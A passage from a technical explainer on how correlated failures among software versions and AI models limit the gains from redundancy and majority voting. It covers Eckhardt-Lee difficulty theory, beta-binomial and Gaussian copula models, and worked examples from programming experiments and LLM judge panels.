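|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600% | 1.000% | 1.600% |
| 3 | 0.648% | 0.280% | 0.928% |
| 5 | 0.683% | 0.086% | 0.768% |
| 7 | 0.710% | 0.027% | 0.737% |
| 9 | 0.733% | 0.009% | 0.742% |
| 21 | 0.826% | 0.000% | 0.826% |

The first few extra models remove most errors on the moderately hard inputs. After seven models, few of those errors remain, and the growing number of errors on the hardest inputs pushes the total towards its limit of 1%. Seven is also the optimal number of models in one of Eckhardt and Lee's own examples.

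In this example a vote of any size still beats a single model. If the hardest inputs were the only ones that caused errors, every vote would be worse than a single model, even though a single model would be wrong on just 0.6% of inputs. Condorcet's reasoning, by which voting helps whenever each voter is right more than half the time, therefore fails when difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee prove that a majority does at least as well as a single program, on average, if no input has a difficulty above one half. (They also prove this under a weaker condition, which allows some harder inputs if enough easier ones balance them.)

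Because the all-fail rate is A = E[θ^m], it can only fall or stay the same as models are added, so a person who needs just one system to work is no worse off having another to try. The rate can't fall below the share of inputs on which every possible model fails.

### Different methods of development

So far all the programs have come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them come from different methods of development, for example with different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for teams using one method may be easy for teams using another. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, then

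P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common. Programs from method A fail on 1% of the first kind and 9% of the second, and programs from method B do the reverse. Every program has an error rate of 5%, so two programs that failed independently would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. Two programs from the same method fail together on 0.41%, but a pair with one program from each method fails together on only 0.09%.

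Two different difficulty functions can easily have a positive covariance, as they do when the same inputs are hard for both methods but to different degrees. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies this theory to image models, therefore overstates it by concluding that failures will be negatively correlated if the functions differ. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They knew of one experiment in which it was negative, but considered it rather contrived.

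Mixing methods can help even when the covariance is positive. The identity

E[θ_A θ_B] = ½ E[θ_A²] + ½ E[θ_B²] − ½ E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]

shows that a mixed pair fails together less often than the average of the two unmixed pairs, unless the difficulty functions are the same. It may still be worse than the better unmixed pair. If method B produces much less reliable programs, two programs from method A can be the safer choice, which is what happened when Bhardwaj and colleagues paired Mistral Small with the weaker Ministral.

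The advantage of mixing methods is also less certain for votes. When one working program is enough and the methods are equally good in the relevant sense, the best plan is to spread the programs as evenly as possible over the methods, so five programs would be split two, two and one over three methods. Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for a two-out-of-three vote. Littlewood and colleagues note that a vote among three programs built by three equally reliable methods can even be worse than a vote among three programs built by one method.

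### The experiment with 27 programmers

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of a million inputs. In that trial, six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

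These results give a rough estimate of how much difficulty varied. On average, a pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs per million. The square of the average error rate accounts for only 0.5 of these, so Var(θ) was about 12.5 per million. The standard deviation of difficulty was therefore about 0.35%, five times the average of 0.07%.

According to the published counts, at least two of three programs failed together on about 37 inputs per million on average, so majority voting still cut failures by a factor of 19 compared with a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the voting failure rate would have been about 1 per million.

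Some of the shared failures occurred because programmers made the same mistake in reasoning. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them, which may be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed on 231 inputs for this reason and another on 37, and the first also failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguities in the specification caused the shared mistakes.

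### The same question for code written by AI

When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment, their coding agents produced 69 programs in three programming languages. Of the 48 that passed the 200 tests, 27 never failed in the main trial.

The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so the difficulty of those inputs was about 37.5%. Programs in all three languages shared these failures. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a mathematical shortcut than a misreading of it.

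A vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. About nine-tenths of the gain came from inputs on which hardly any other program failed, mainly the failures of one unreliable program, which had 10,469. On the 419 inputs where failures were shared, the average fell only from 157 to 131. Adding more programs to the vote would lower it slowly. If 37.5% of the programs in a population failed on each of these inputs, a majority vote of nine programs drawn from that population would still be wrong on about 91 of them.

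A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covers many more tasks. The researchers had 12 models write programs for 224 competition problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They dropped programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than would be expected if they failed independently. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, 72% did.

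Their baseline treats all the tests within each of these two groups as equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts an excess over such a baseline even for programs that have nothing in common, so the excess alone does not show that the models reason in similar ways.

Better evidence comes from comparing programs by the same model with programs by different models. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that improvement it actually achieved. For votes among three programs, the shares were:

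| What the programs may have in common | All three share it | At least two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

The gap in the first row suggests that each model has its own difficulty function, as in Littlewood and Miller's theory. If difficulty depended only on the problem, changing the model would make no difference. The functions still overlap heavily, since voting across different models achieved less than half of the possible improvement. Even the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, was fully correct slightly less often than GPT-OSS alone (97% against 98%).

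Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures tended to be less similar to those of other models. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found the opposite for multiple-choice questions. The statistic that Nogueira and colleagues used may partly explain the difference. It is φ multiplied by a number that depends only on the number of tests, so, like φ, it cannot be high when one model fails much more often than the other. Their study also left out the largest models of its time, so its percentages may not hold for current ones.

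Different failures can have the same cause. In one problem about connected areas on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs had the same flaw: they relied on totals such as the size of the grid without examining its layout. Programs like these may look fairly independent on one set of tests and then fail together when the inputs that expose the flaw are more common in actual use.

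### A random model and a particular pool

The theory gives average results for models drawn at random from a population, so it does not give the joint failure rate of five particular models that a company has already chosen. In Knight and Leveson's data, some three-program votes were less reliable than some single programs, although voting was much better on average. For a particular pair, each model either fails on an input or does not, and the covariance of their error indicators replaces Var(θ). That covariance can be negative even if the population has a constant difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads in two tosses, which does not show that a coin is biased.

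Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a new project, because this would require many independently written programs. Coding agents have made such programs cheap to write. Leading AI models are harder to sample, since only a few companies build them. Analysts therefore usually assume a shape for the mixing distribution, such as the Beta distribution, and fit it to observed failure counts.

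The assumption of independent development is also doubtful for AI models, which often share training data. Suppose that a popular dataset has a 50% chance of containing a wrong answer to some question, and that every model trained on it learns whatever answer it contains. The difficulty of the question is 50%, so two independently developed models would both get it wrong with probability 25%. If both models train on the same copy of the dataset, the probability is 50%. In general, with C standing for whatever the developers share,

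P(both fail on x) = θ(x)² + Var(θ(x | C))

where θ(x | C) is the difficulty of x once C is fixed, and the variance is taken over the forms that C might have had. This extra variance comes on top of the variance between inputs, so p² + Var(θ) is too low. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, develops the theory for such common influences. (A shared component that fails as a unit, such as a common search tool, can instead be treated as a shock that hits every model at once.)

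If every model in a pool is trained on the same data, an analyst can account for their shared mistakes by defining the population as models trained on that data. The inputs that produce those mistakes then count as difficult. This does not work when only some of the models share data, because the models are then no longer exchangeable, and a single difficulty function cannot describe both the pairs that share data and the pairs that do not.

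## How can the number of failing models be described with two parameters?

The Beta distribution is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with two parameters, a and b. An analyst who uses it as the mixing distribution assumes that the difficulties of the inputs follow one of these curves. The failure count S then has a beta-binomial distribution, and a and b replace thousands of unknown difficulties.

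In *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, Nicola and Goyal (1990) proposed this distribution for separately written versions of a program. Their reliability model for a group of versions can use either measured failure counts or a chosen distribution such as this one. They also studied a scheme in which versions correct one another at checkpoints, which seemed to work only when the versions' failures were weakly correlated.

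### The formula

The average difficulty, and so the marginal error rate, is p = a/(a + b). If a and b are both small, most inputs are either very easy or very hard. If both are large, nearly all inputs have a difficulty close to the average. The probability that exactly s of m models fail is

P(S = s) = C(m, s) B(a + s, b + m − s) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of t^(a−1) (1 − t)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. Adding up the terms from s = k to s = m gives the probability of a threshold failure.

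The variance of a Beta distribution is ab / [(a + b)² (a + b + 1)]. Dividing it by p(1 − p), which equals ab/(a + b)², gives the phi coefficient:

φ = 1/(a + b + 1)

The all-fail rate has a simpler form:

A = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

The first factor is the probability that one model fails. Each later factor is the probability that the next model fails, given that all the previous ones have failed. These factors rise towards 1 because each failure is evidence that the input is hard.

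### Two ways to fit it

The method of moments chooses a and b so that the model has the observed error rate and the observed average φ. Rearranging the formulas for p and φ gives

a + b = (1 − φ)/φ, a = p(a + b), b = (1 − p)(a + b)

An analyst can therefore fit the model to a published summary without seeing the individual answers. For the method to work, φ must be positive, because differences in difficulty between inputs can only produce positive correlation.

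Maximum likelihood instead uses the a and b that make the observed failure counts most probable. These values maximise the sum of N_s log P(S = s), where N_s is the number of test inputs on which s models failed. No formula gives them directly, but a computer finds them quickly. This method needs the full histogram of S. The two methods can give quite different results when the Beta curve fits the data poorly.

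### A worked example with nine judges

The nine models on Kohli's panel came from seven families and were released in 2024 and 2025. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A model was wrong if it disagreed with the most common answer among 100 human annotators. Error rates ranged from 28.2% to 35.6% and averaged 32.5%, and the mean φ was 0.391.

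From these figures, a + b = 0.609/0.391 = 1.558, so a = 0.506 and b = 1.052. If one judge is wrong, the probability that a second is wrong too is 1.506/2.558, or 59%. If both are wrong, the probability for a third is 70%, and if the first eight are wrong, the probability for the ninth is 89%. Multiplying the probabilities for all nine judges gives a 4.7% chance that they all fail. The observed rate was 5.1%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

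The rest of the histogram follows from Kohli's breakdown of how the votes split. For example, the judges split eight to one on 178 items, and the eight were right on 140 of them, so exactly one judge was wrong on those 140. The same reasoning gives the other observed counts below. The two columns on the right are calculated from the published error rates and φ.

| Judges wrong | Items observed | Beta-binomial | Independent judges |
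|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 | 288 | 29 |
| 1 | 140 | 145 | 126 |
| 2 | 103 | 108 | 243 |
| 3 | 108 | 90 | 273 |
| 4 | 68 | 78 | 197 |
| 5 to 8 | 240 | 243 | 132 |
| 9 | 51 | 47 | 0.04 |

Under the beta-binomial model, the probability that at least five judges are wrong is 29.1%, which matches the observed share. The model is furthest off at three wrong judges, where it predicts 90 items and the observed count is 108. A chi-squared test, which squares each difference between the observed and predicted counts, divides it by the predicted count and sums the results, gives 5.7 with four degrees of freedom. If the model were exactly right, a total at least that large would arise by chance about 22% of the time.

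The curve fits very well given that it uses only the average error rate and the average correlation, and it predicts the all-fail rate much better than the effective number did.

Under the fitted curve, adding similar judges without limit would reduce the share of items that most judges get wrong only from 29.1% to 28.1%, which is the share of items with a difficulty above one half. Zhu's shortcut of treating a large pool as 1/φ independent classifiers, which he admits abuses the central limit theorem, gives 27.5%. The all-fail rate would fall more, halving to 2.4% if the panel grew from nine judges to 18.

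### Five wrong judges and a wrong vote

Since the items have three possible answers, the correct one can still win if five wrong votes split three to two. This made little difference in Kohli's data. At least five judges were wrong on 291 items, and the vote was wrong on 280 of them. Five of the 11 exceptions were ties that happened to be resolved in favor of the correct answer.

Independent judges would have split their wrong votes much more often. At least five of them would be wrong on 13% of items, but in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same habits of error, the vote was about 94% accurate, so it was wrong on only 6%. The real panel's vote was 72.0% accurate, practically the same as the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%.

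Better ways of combining the votes did not close this gap. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error patterns without an answer key, lowered it to 70.7%. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points, but identifying that judge requires labelled data.

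Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the mean φ, to 0.456, and lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%.

### How much of the correlation is difficulty?

Kohli attributes only a small part of the gap to some items being harder than others. To measure this, he sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and simulated judges who voted independently within each group. Differences between the groups explained 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% when he used ten groups. He also shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same group. The mean φ dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so the grouping accounts for little of the correlation.

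These groups are based on difficulty for people, but an item that is easy for people can be hard for models. Disagreement among the judges correlated only at 0.30 with disagreement among the annotators. Each group therefore probably still contained items that varied widely in difficulty for models, so 6.8% is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

Research on repeated answers from a single model reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found almost no dependence between a model's answers to the same problem after accounting for how often the model solves that problem. This implies that the correlation across a whole benchmark comes from differences in difficulty between problems, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also argues. The lack of dependence is much less surprising here than it would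 be for nine different models, because the computer draws a single model's answers independently.

Failure counts alone cannot settle the dispute. Bay and Yearick rely on de Finetti's theorem, which shows that exchangeable models from a pool that could in principle grow forever behave exactly as if each input had a hidden failure probability and the models failed independently with that probability. A systematic error that all the models share will therefore look like difficulty. The distinction does not matter for estimating P(S ≥ k), but it matters for lowering that probability, since a new kind of model might not make the shared error but would still struggle with an ambiguous question.

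The 51 items that all nine judges got wrong show signs of both. Of these, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22, fewer than half the annotators agreed on any one answer. But on 26 of the 51, the judges saw a contradiction where people saw none, which looks like a shared habit.

### Predicting votes on new questions

The fit to Kohli's panel was checked on the same items used to make it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026). They asked each of three small models the same school mathematics questions 32 times and took a majority vote over its answers. They fitted the beta-binomial model by moments to four answers per question on half of the questions, then predicted the accuracy of the 32-answer vote on the other half. The beta-binomial prediction was off by 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points, while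 a prediction that assumed independent answers was off by 18 to 24.

When Yu and colleagues fitted the model to all the data, the error was at most 1.5 points. The models they tested also show that correlation does not always make a vote worse than independence predicts:

| Model | Vote accuracy if answers were independent | Observed vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.9% | 79.3% |
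| Mistral-7B | 20.6% | 42.4% |

Mistral was right on fewer than half of its attempts. If those attempts had been independent, a majority vote over many of them would nearly always have been wrong. But there were some questions that Mistral usually answered correctly, and the vote was right on those.

The beta-binomial model suits this setting unusually well because 32 answers from one model to one prompt are exchangeable. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, applied it to three different models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which gave daily advice to buy or sell shares. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, and Zhang gives the accuracy of their majority as 59.9%, compared with 64.9% for independent voters. The Beta curve is an assumption, because correlations between pairs do not determine the accuracy of a vote, but it hardly matters here. If each model is right 60% of the time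 and the correlation is 0.96, the majority's accuracy must lie between 59% and 61%, whatever the curve.

### Where one smooth curve fails

The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment show what can go wrong when failures are rare. Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, give the full histogram of failures on the million test inputs. The moment fit to it has a = 0.039 and b = 55, and maximum likelihood gives about a = 0.059 and b = 84. The predictions are rounded:

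| Programs failing | Inputs observed | Fit by moments | Fit by maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,138 | 12,600 | 14,200 |
| 2 | 551 | 2,130 | 1,790 |
| 3 | 343 | 460 | 280 |
| 4 | 242 | 107 | 48 |
| 5 or more | 119 | 34 | 10 |

Both fits predict far too many inputs on which exactly two programs fail and far too few on which five or more do. Maximum likelihood does worse on the largest failures because the 15,138 inputs on which a single program failed dominate the fit. A curve that describes those inputs well assigns too little probability to the few hard inputs.

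The accuracy of the moment fit depends on the event being predicted. For a two-out-of-three vote, it predicts 38 failures per million inputs, close to the observed average of 37 over all possible groups of three programs. For all three programs failing together, it predicts 0.46 per million, while the observed average is 1.1. The vote's failure rate depends mostly on how often pairs of programs fail together, which the fit is designed to reproduce, but the rate at which all three fail depends on the hardest inputs.

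When the tested pool is larger than the group that will be used, an analyst can average over every possible group without a curve, as Lee and Eckhardt did. A curve is necessary when the group is at least as large as the pool and simultaneous failures are too rare to count.

The Beta curve also cannot represent inputs on which every possible model fails, such as questions with a faulty answer key. As the pool size m grows, the all-fail rate predicted by the curve falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to m^(−b), while the real rate levels off above zero.

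Another weakness of the two-parameter model is that it treats all the AI models as alike. For any two of Kohli's judges, the fitted curve predicts that both are wrong on 19% of items. The published error rates and correlations imply a figure of about 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (φ = 0.60), but only 14% for Gemini and Llama 4 Scout (φ = 0.16). These differences largely cancel out in the failure count of the full panel, but they matter when choosing two judges from it.

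Unequal error rates can distort the estimate more. If a judge with an error rate of 1% replaced one of the nine, all nine could be wrong together on at most 1% of items, but a beta-binomial model fitted to the new averages would still predict about 2%.

### Extending the model

An analyst can allow for unequal error rates by giving each model its own tendency to fail. In a common version, the log-odds that model i fails on an input are u + c_i, where u depends only on the input and c_i only on the model. The failure count on any one input then follows the Poisson-binomial distribution, and averaging over u gives the count's overall distribution. This requires one parameter for each model instead of a single error rate for all of them, and it still doesn't allow some pairs of models to be more closely related than others.

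A finite mixture deals with the other problem by sorting inputs into a few groups, each with its own difficulty. Two groups greatly improve the fit to the 27 programs. If 0.17% of inputs have a difficulty of 8.7% and the rest have a difficulty of 0.056%, the predicted numbers of inputs with two, three, four, and five or more failures are about 558, 358, 205 and 133. The observed numbers were 551, 343, 242 and 119. This model has only one more parameter than the beta-binomial model, though the number of groups was chosen after seeing the data.

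The groups can also correspond to physical conditions. *Modeling of Externally-Induced/Common-Cause Faults in Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Kim and Shin, 1994) models computers with several copies of the same hardware. In normal conditions the copies fail independently, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. During electromagnetic interference, such as lightning, it follows a beta-binomial distribution whose difficulties all lie above the normal failure rate. Kim and Shin had almost no real data on such faults, so they tested the beta-binomial part on simulated faults. It fitted well, but each failure in their simulation raised the probability of the next by a fixed amount, which is close to how a beta-binomial distribution arises.

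Mixtures can help even when there is no answer key. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates language models' error rates from their repeated ratings alone, using a mixture with one group of items for each true class. With a binomial distribution in each group, the method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31. With a beta-binomial distribution in each group, it still underestimated the rate in 26 settings, but the median error was 0.13. When ratings are strongly correlated, the binomial version underestimates error because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy.

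## How does a Gaussian copula turn pairwise correlations into a joint failure probability?

The beta-binomial model gives every AI model the same error rate and every pair the same correlation. A copula lets error rates differ between models, and some copulas also let correlations differ between pairs. A copula is a function that combines the models' separate error rates into one joint distribution by specifying only the dependence between their failures.

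### What a copula is

Suppose that each model has a hidden score on every input and fails on the inputs where its score is worst. Let V_i be the share of inputs on which model i scores at least as badly as on the present one. Whatever the scale of the scores, V_i is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and a model with error rate p_i fails when V_i ≤ p_i. The copula K is the joint distribution of these shares:

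K(v_1, …, v_m) = P(V_1 ≤ v_1, …, V_m ≤ v_m)

Inserting the models' error rates into the copula K gives the all-fail rate, A = K(p_1, …, p_m). For independent models, K is the product of its arguments, so two models with error rates of 10% fail together on 1% of inputs. If the models' scores always rank the inputs in the same order, K is the smallest of its arguments, and the same two models fail together on 10% of inputs.

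Abe Sklar's 1959 theorem guarantees that every joint distribution has a copula. But nobody observes the scores behind a 0/1 error, so test results for two models give the copula's value at only one point, (p_1, p_2), and many different copulas share that value. The analyst has to choose one, which affects the predicted probability of joint failure for larger pools and for rarer errors.

### The one-factor model

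The Gaussian copula is the copula of scores that follow a joint normal distribution. In its simplest form, each score has a shared part and a private part:

Z_i = √r U + √(1 − r) ε_i

U and all the ε_i are independent standard normal variables. U takes the same value for every model on a given input, so it acts as the input's difficulty, while ε_i is specific to model i. The squared weights add up to 1, so Z_i is also standard normal. Two scores share only the term √r U, so their correlation, called the latent correlation, is r.

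Model i fails when its score Z_i exceeds the threshold t_i = Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i), where p_i is the model's error rate and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. (Φ is unrelated to the phi coefficient φ.) An error rate of 5% gives a threshold of 1.64, and an error rate of 20% gives 0.84.

Now fix the difficulty at U = u. Model i fails if ε_i is greater than (t_i − √r u)/√(1 − r), which has probability

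q_i(u) = Φ( (√r u − t_i) / √(1 − r) )

Once u is fixed, only the private parts vary, so the models fail independently. If they all have the same error rate, they share one function q(u), and the failure count is binomial for each u. Averaging over u gives

P(S ≥ k) = ∫ n(u) Σ C(m, s) q(u)^s (1 − q(u))^(m − s) du

where n(u) is the standard normal density and the sum runs from s = k to s = m. A computer can replace the integral with a weighted sum over a few dozen values of u. This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula again, with the distribution of q(U) as the mixing distribution in place of a Beta curve.

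When error rates differ, a short recursion replaces the binomial formula. Let R_j(s) be the probability, for a fixed u, that exactly s of the first j models fail. Start with R_0(0) = 1 and add one model at a time:

R_j(s) = R_(j−1)(s) × (1 − q_j(u)) + R_(j−1)(s − 1) × q_j(u)

There are s failures after a model is added if s of the earlier models failed and the new one succeeds, or if s − 1 failed and the new one fails. After m steps, this gives the whole distribution of S at that u. The last step is to average that distribution over u.

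Take three models with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. If their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong on 3.3% of inputs. Suppose instead r = 0.6. On a fairly hard input, with u = 1, the models fail with probabilities of 8%, 21% and 46%, and the recursion gives a 13.7% chance that at least two fail. Across all inputs, the majority is wrong 7.9% of the time, so the best model alone, at 5%, would be wrong less often than the vote.

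### Exams and loans

Two fields developed this model long before anyone applied it to AI. One was psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, where the latent correlation is called the tetrachoric correlation. Chen traces it to Karl Pearson, who in 1900 wanted to correlate characteristics that could not be measured on a scale.

Work on bank lending led to the same equations. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991) includes a 1987 memo about a portfolio of equal loans to companies whose asset values are correlated. A company defaults when its assets fall too low. U represents the state of the economy, and the number of defaults corresponds to the failure count. The Basel II international bank capital rules build on this model.

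The one-factor model is an item response model, a type of model psychometricians use to analyse exams. Item response models give the probability that a person answers a question correctly as a function of the person's ability and the question's difficulty. For joint failure, the inputs take the place of the people and the AI models take the place of the questions. In the one-factor model, Φ⁻¹(q_i(u)) is a straight line in u with slope √(r/(1 − r)). Using log-odds instead of Φ⁻¹ gives the extension of the beta-binomial model in which each AI model has its own tendency to fail.

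Psychometricians often let the slopes differ as well. In the copula, this means replacing r with a separate r_i for each model, which makes the latent correlation between models i and j √(r_i r_j). Some models can then depend more on the shared difficulty than others. A single factor still can't represent extra correlation between particular pairs, such as two models from the same company.

### Why φ can't take the place of r

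The phi coefficient φ measures correlation after the scores are converted to 0/1 errors. This conversion discards information, because a narrow success counts the same as an easy one, so φ is closer to zero than the latent correlation r. For two models that each fail half the time, φ = (2/π) arcsin r, so r = 0.6 gives φ = 0.41. The gap widens as errors become rarer. With r still at 0.6, φ is 0.27 for error rates of 5% and 0.18 for 1%.

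The latent correlation r is the value at which two normal scores both exceed their thresholds as often as the two models fail together. On Kohli's panel of nine judges, the mean error rate was 32.5% and the mean φ was 0.391. The identity for two models gives a joint error rate of 0.325² + 0.391 × 0.325 × 0.675, or 19.1%. An error rate of 32.5% corresponds to a threshold of 0.454, and the latent correlation that produces the 19.1% joint error rate is 0.59.

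The table compares the observed results with the one-factor model's predictions, first using the correct r and then using φ instead.

| | Observed | r = 0.59 | r = 0.391 (φ inserted by mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two given judges both wrong (average) | 19.1% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| No judge wrong | 29.0% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| At least five wrong | 29.1% | 28.8% | 25.9% |
| All nine wrong | 5.1% | 5.0% | 1.7% |

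The first row shows that the substitution is wrong even under the copula's own assumptions, because it does not reproduce the pairwise failures from which φ was calculated. At this error rate, a latent correlation of 0.391 produces a φ of only 0.245. The mistake lowers the majority-failure rate by about three percentage points, but it cuts the all-fail rate to a third of its correct value. The underestimate can be far greater with larger pools or rarer errors, and it is easy to misread as evidence that real models have an extra, unexplained tendency to fail together.

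With the correct r, the Gaussian model predicts the all-fail rate about as well as the beta-binomial model, which gave 4.7%. Both predictions are within the sampling error of the observed rate, so the panel's results don't favor either model. The models also make similar predictions for a panel twice the size, with 18 judges: the all-fail rate would fall to 2.6% under the Gaussian model and 2.4% under the beta-binomial model.

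### Fitting the model to test results

Pairwise fitting sets each threshold from the model's error rate and then solves for r one pair at a time, as above. It is quick and needs only published error rates and joint error rates. It also leaves the full failure count unused, so an analyst can check the fitted model against it. The method works poorly when failures are rare, because any two models that never fail together in a test get r = −1, however short the test was.

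Maximum likelihood instead uses the complete pattern of successes and failures on every input. It chooses the thresholds and r, or the separate r_i, that maximise

Σ log ∫ n(u) Π q_i(u)^(E_i) (1 − q_i(u))^(1 − E_i) du

where the sum runs over the test inputs and the product over the models. Inputs on which three or more models fail together now influence the estimate directly. If the one-factor model is right, both methods should give similar answers on a large test. If they differ by much, the assumed form of dependence is probably wrong.

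A complete correlation matrix gives every pair its own latent correlation, so related models can be more strongly correlated than others. Twelve models have 66 correlations, and the 67 models that Chen studied have 2,211. The likelihood involves an integral with one dimension per model, so analysts usually fit the matrix pair by pair.

Correlations estimated separately may be inconsistent. If model A has a latent correlation of 0.9 with model B, and B has 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. If a noisy estimate puts it at 0.2, no set of scores can have all three correlations. In a large matrix, the inconsistency appears as a negative eigenvalue, which would mean that some weighted sum of the scores has a negative variance.

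*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) repairs such a matrix by raising any negative eigenvalues to a small positive number and rebuilding the matrix. It then rescales the matrix so that each score again has a correlation of 1 with itself. The repair changes the correlations, so the copula no longer reproduces every pair exactly. Chen's matrix had 26 negative eigenvalues, and a similar repair lowered its mean correlation from 0.78 to 0.74.

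### Simulating failures under a full matrix

With a general correlation matrix Σ, there is no single U to average over, so the one-dimensional integral is no longer available. Simulation takes its place:

1. Find a matrix L for which L Lᵀ = Σ.
2. Draw m independent standard normal numbers and multiply them by L. The results are scores with the required correlations.
3. Mark model i as failed if its score exceeds t_i, and count the failures.
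4. Repeat many times. The share of draws with at least k failures estimates P(S ≥ k).

The precision of the estimate depends on how rare the event is. With the 400,000 draws that Chen used, a probability of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points. An event with a probability of one in 100,000 would turn up only about four times, so estimating it requires far more draws or a method that samples the hard inputs more often. More draws reduce the simulation error, but not the error in correlations estimated from a few hundred test questions.

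Turkmen and colleagues used this procedure to check the copula on three datasets. They fitted a matrix to 12 or 13 language models at a time, simulated errors from it, and plotted the simulated failure counts beside the real ones. The joint error rates of pairs matched because the fit is designed to reproduce them. The match in failure counts is better evidence, and they describe it as close. But they judged it from the plots, on the same data used for fitting, so they could have missed small errors in the probability of the rarest events.

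### The limit of a large vote

Turkmen and colleagues also ask what happens to a vote when the pool grows without end. Suppose that every model has error rate p, below one half, and that every pair has latent correlation r. As with any mixing distribution, the error rate of the vote then approaches the share of inputs that most models get wrong. Those are the inputs on which q(U) is above one half, which happens when √r U exceeds t, so the limit is

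P(U > t/√r) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) / √r )

At r = 1 the limit equals p, since identical models gain nothing from voting. It falls towards zero as r does.

They prove that no other way of combining the answers can beat this limit, provided that true and false statements are equally common and that the models' errors do not depend on whether a statement is true or false. The limit holds because the shared difficulty is hidden. If 70% of the models call a statement true, it may be an easy true statement or a hard false one, and more answers of the same kind won't show which it is.

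The main experiment used 4,183 medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset, each turned into two statements, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. Twelve models, including GPT-5-chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each statement with a single word. They were wrong 25.4% of the time on average, and their mean latent correlation was 0.55. The formula gives a limit of Φ(−0.662/0.742), or 18.6%. The next table adds the other two datasets, with limits calculated from the published averages.

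| Dataset | Average error rate | Mean r | Limit for an endless vote | Vote of the actual pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 25.4% | 0.55 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| MMLU (general exams) | 22.7% | 0.60 | 16.7% | 17.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 5.5% | 0.90 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The close match for the medical questions is partly luck. With those averages, the one-factor model predicts an error rate of 19.9% for a vote of 12 models, a percentage point higher than the actual rate. On the film reviews, the vote's error rate was below the theoretical limit. The theorem assumes that all models have equal error rates and equal correlations, so neither result contradicts it. In real pools, some models are better than others, and five well-chosen models made errors on 16.3% of the medical statements.

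Turkmen and colleagues use the limit to explain saturation, the point at which adding models stops helping. The theory explains the small gains well, but saturation in their experiments has a second cause. Their preferred method of combining answers looks up each pattern of answers in a table built from training data. With 12 models there are 4,096 possible patterns, many of them rare or missing in that data. As a result, the error rate on the medical statements rose from 16.3% with five models to 18.8% with all 12, whereas under the copula extra models could never make an ideal combination worse.

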